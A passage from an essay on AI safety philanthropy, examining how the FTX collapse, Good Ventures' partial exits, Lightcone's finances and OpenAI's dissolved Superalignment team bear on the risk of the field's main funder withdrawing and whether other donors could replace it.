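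Anthropic did much better than the nonprofits. FTX had invested $500 million in the company, about 16 times the Future Fund's grants for AI safety. That money had bought shares, which the administrators sold in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, so Anthropic repaid nothing. The law on fraudulent transfers generally protects a recipient that acted in good faith and gave fair value in return. A company that sold shares or services can often show this, but a charity that accepted a gift usually can't. Non-philanthropic funding therefore carries a lower risk of having to return the money, regardless of how much demand there is for the work.

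The collapse is weaker evidence about selection between agendas. The Future Fund was only nine months old, so many of its grants had paid for expansion rather than for established teams, and a larger donor remained. Money was also only one reason projects ended. Lightcone closed its shared Berkeley office for AI safety researchers in 2023. In a statement quoted in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, Habryka said he had come to doubt whether the community he was helping to build was good for the world. He had these doubts before the collapse, which added to them.

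### Good Ventures leaves some areas

Good Ventures' partial withdrawal in 2024 is a closer parallel because it involved the main funder's own money. Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of areas, which made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants and less than 10 percent of any one programme. It had expanded into more causes than its leaders had time and energy for. It had already told the affected grantees, and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

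Good Ventures did not list the areas, so other donors had to work out where the gaps were. Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI*, compiled his own list after helping SFF to choose grants:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- work on whether AI systems could be sentient, and on how to regulate explosive economic growth
- outreach to high school students
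- the "rationality" community, a network of people interested in better reasoning, which includes Lightcone and MIRI

Todd guessed such groups could approach only about 25 percent of the available philanthropic money. The same was true of some groups that Open Philanthropy had turned down for other reasons, including most working on agent foundations. He estimated these organisations faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's latest round. A project that would have just qualified for $1 million elsewhere therefore had to be expected to achieve the same results with between $330,000 and $670,000.

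Todd had read the applications, so his estimate is worth taking seriously, but it is one person's judgement of a single round. SFF responded to the gaps by giving more than $19 million, above its initial target of $5 million to $15 million, but Todd still thought many good projects needed more.

Berger (2024) posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments on *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz said he had cut areas in which he had little conviction and which had the "highest pain potential". He was concerned about bad publicity, but also about energy, attention, stress and political influence, which he considered scarcer than money.

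Donors, like companies, may be unwilling to fund work that produces unwelcome results. *lukeprog's Quick takes* confirmed that Good Ventures did not see itself as the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, although the boundaries were fuzzy and Open Philanthropy still recommended such work to other donors. If the main funder left gradually, it might first stop funding the work that causes it the most trouble, such as political advocacy, even if that work had no other funder. The formula describes a complete departure better than a gradual one.

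Lightcone's experience shows what replacing a main funder can look like. Open Philanthropy cut back its support in 2023. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure* records $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong. Good Ventures then stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone. Together, the collapse of FTX and the loss of the main funder cut Lightcone's annual spending from about $8 million to about $3 million. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency founder, helped it survive 2023 by giving $1 million each, and others gave smaller sums. SFF continued its support, and Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants still covered part of Lightcone's work.

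Customers paid to hold events at Lightcone's venue, Lighthaven, but LessWrong is free to read. Lighthaven earned about $1.8 million in 2024, well above the $1 million Habryka had projected. He estimated that advertising on LessWrong would bring in about $40,000 a year, while running the site cost more than $1 million. Without donors, Lightcone would have become a conference business, and a struggling one, because Lighthaven's upkeep and interest came to $2.6 million in 2024, $0.8 million more than it earned. Habryka expected the venue to break even in 2025. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* reports that about $500,000 of Lightcone's funding went to Lighthaven in the previous year.

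Some of the exits proved temporary. According to an October 2025 update, Good Ventures was again open to research on digital minds and to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a platform where donors share the cost of grants, and listed Moskovitz as a funder for about $5 million in the first round. The update came less than 16 months after the announcement of the exits. That is a short time for a foundation, but many small nonprofits don't have enough cash to last that long, so some former grantees may no longer exist by the time a donor changes its mind.

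### Companies and governments leave too

Money from companies can disappear just as suddenly. In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team was supposed to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. One idea was to build an automated alignment researcher and scale up its work with large amounts of computing power.

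In December 2023 OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside research, with Eric Schmidt's support. Universities, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for one-year fellowships worth $150,000. The subjects included interpretability and ways for weaker systems to supervise stronger ones, and few companies would have funded outside work on either.

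Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months into its planned four years. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, despite the 20 percent share OpenAI had pledged, and that safety had come second to new products. He joined Anthropic later that month to continue similar research, so work on the agenda continued at another company. Outside grantees could not move as easily, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have held a second round of those grants.

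Anyone using the formula should therefore consider how long the replacement money will last. A company that takes over a departing donor's entire share but leaves after ten months would replace only about 21 percent of the donor's money over four years. Governments can also stop early, as happened when the Alignment Project's expected second round did not take place. A donor's departure would leave the field more exposed to such decisions, because fewer funders could replace the next one to leave.

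### Could other donors replace the money?

The best reason for optimism is that other donors are quickly increasing their giving. Forecasts for 2026 put AI safety funding from donors other than Coefficient Giving at about $850 million, or about $600 million without the OpenAI Foundation. Both figures exceed the roughly $566 million that all the listed donors gave in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025 and may direct about $350 million in 2026. Even allowing for some double counting, the field might have about as much money in 2026 without Coefficient Giving, its main funder, as it had in total in 2025.

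But other donors already plan to give most of this $850 million, so it would not replace the main funder's money. To replace that money, they would have to give more, or move money from one grantee to another, which would leave a new gap. Some would certainly give more if good organisations were about to close, but they are much less likely to be able to find another $1 billion a year.

Somebody would also have to choose the grants. Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety grants, while Longview has 13 and most other funders have fewer than ten. If Coefficient Giving kept its staff after Tuna and Moskovitz stopped giving, those staff could advise new donors. Smith reports that Coefficient Giving is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and that people expect much of Silicon Valley's new philanthropy to go through it or the OpenAI Foundation. If Coefficient Giving closed,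 these donors would lose its advice when its former grantees most needed their money.

Other donors' gifts may also depend on the main funder's money, since a matching offer can lapse if another donor withdraws. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons on condition that other funders gave $10 million. The others tentatively pledged about $14.3 million, including $5 million from Moskovitz. Without his pledge, the total would have been $9.3 million, just short of the condition, and the round could have lost $15 million. However, Tallinn might have waived the condition, and some of the pledges were minimums.

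Rising wealth from AI company shares might replace the main funder's money. Anthropic's co-founders and employees could eventually give away billions of dollars, and many of them know more about AI safety than most philanthropists do. Their preferences would still affect which work survived. The OpenAI Foundation says its model safety work will support independent testing, industry standards and foundational research. That could help evaluators and perhaps some theorists, but it would probably not help a watchdog that criticises OpenAI. Anthropic's employees might fund that watchdog, but they might be less willing to do so if it also criticised Anthropic.

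A new fortune can also make the field look less dependent on its main funder than it is. Moskovitz recalled that when FTX arrived, "it felt like plurality was happening". Less than a year later he was again by far the largest donor. The new money in 2026 comes from more donors than it did with FTX, but much of their wealth depends on the same two companies.

### Work that may deserve to end

Some of the work that a withdrawal would end may not be worth funding. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its AI safety spending in a year, and the new projects are probably not all as good as the earlier ones. Grantees that lose a donor also have to explain their work to a new one, which can expose a weak plan.

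If the weakest projects ended first, the field would lose a smaller share of its value than of its money. Suppose that donors fund the best projects first, and that each doubling of spending reduces the value of the last dollar by the same percentage. Then

share of value kept = share of money kept × rise in the funding bar

If work kept 25 percent of its potential funding while the bar for funding rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3, as Todd suggests, it would keep between 38 and 75 percent of its value. Both of his figures are guesses, but it is plausible that value would fall by less than funding.

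Some evidence suggests that the weaker projects are no longer very weak. thezvi, who has helped SFF choose grants three times, struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021. By 2025 he found plenty, and many were outgrowing what SFF could support.

The more serious problem is that a complete withdrawal would do most harm to projects without another source of funding, rather than to the weakest ones. Lightcone lost most of its funding even though, according to Habryka, the staff of its former funders still thought well of its work. He was asking for donations at the time, but Good Ventures also said that its exits were not a judgement on the work. Some of the projects without another funder are probably among the best, so the field could lose considerably more of its value than calculated.
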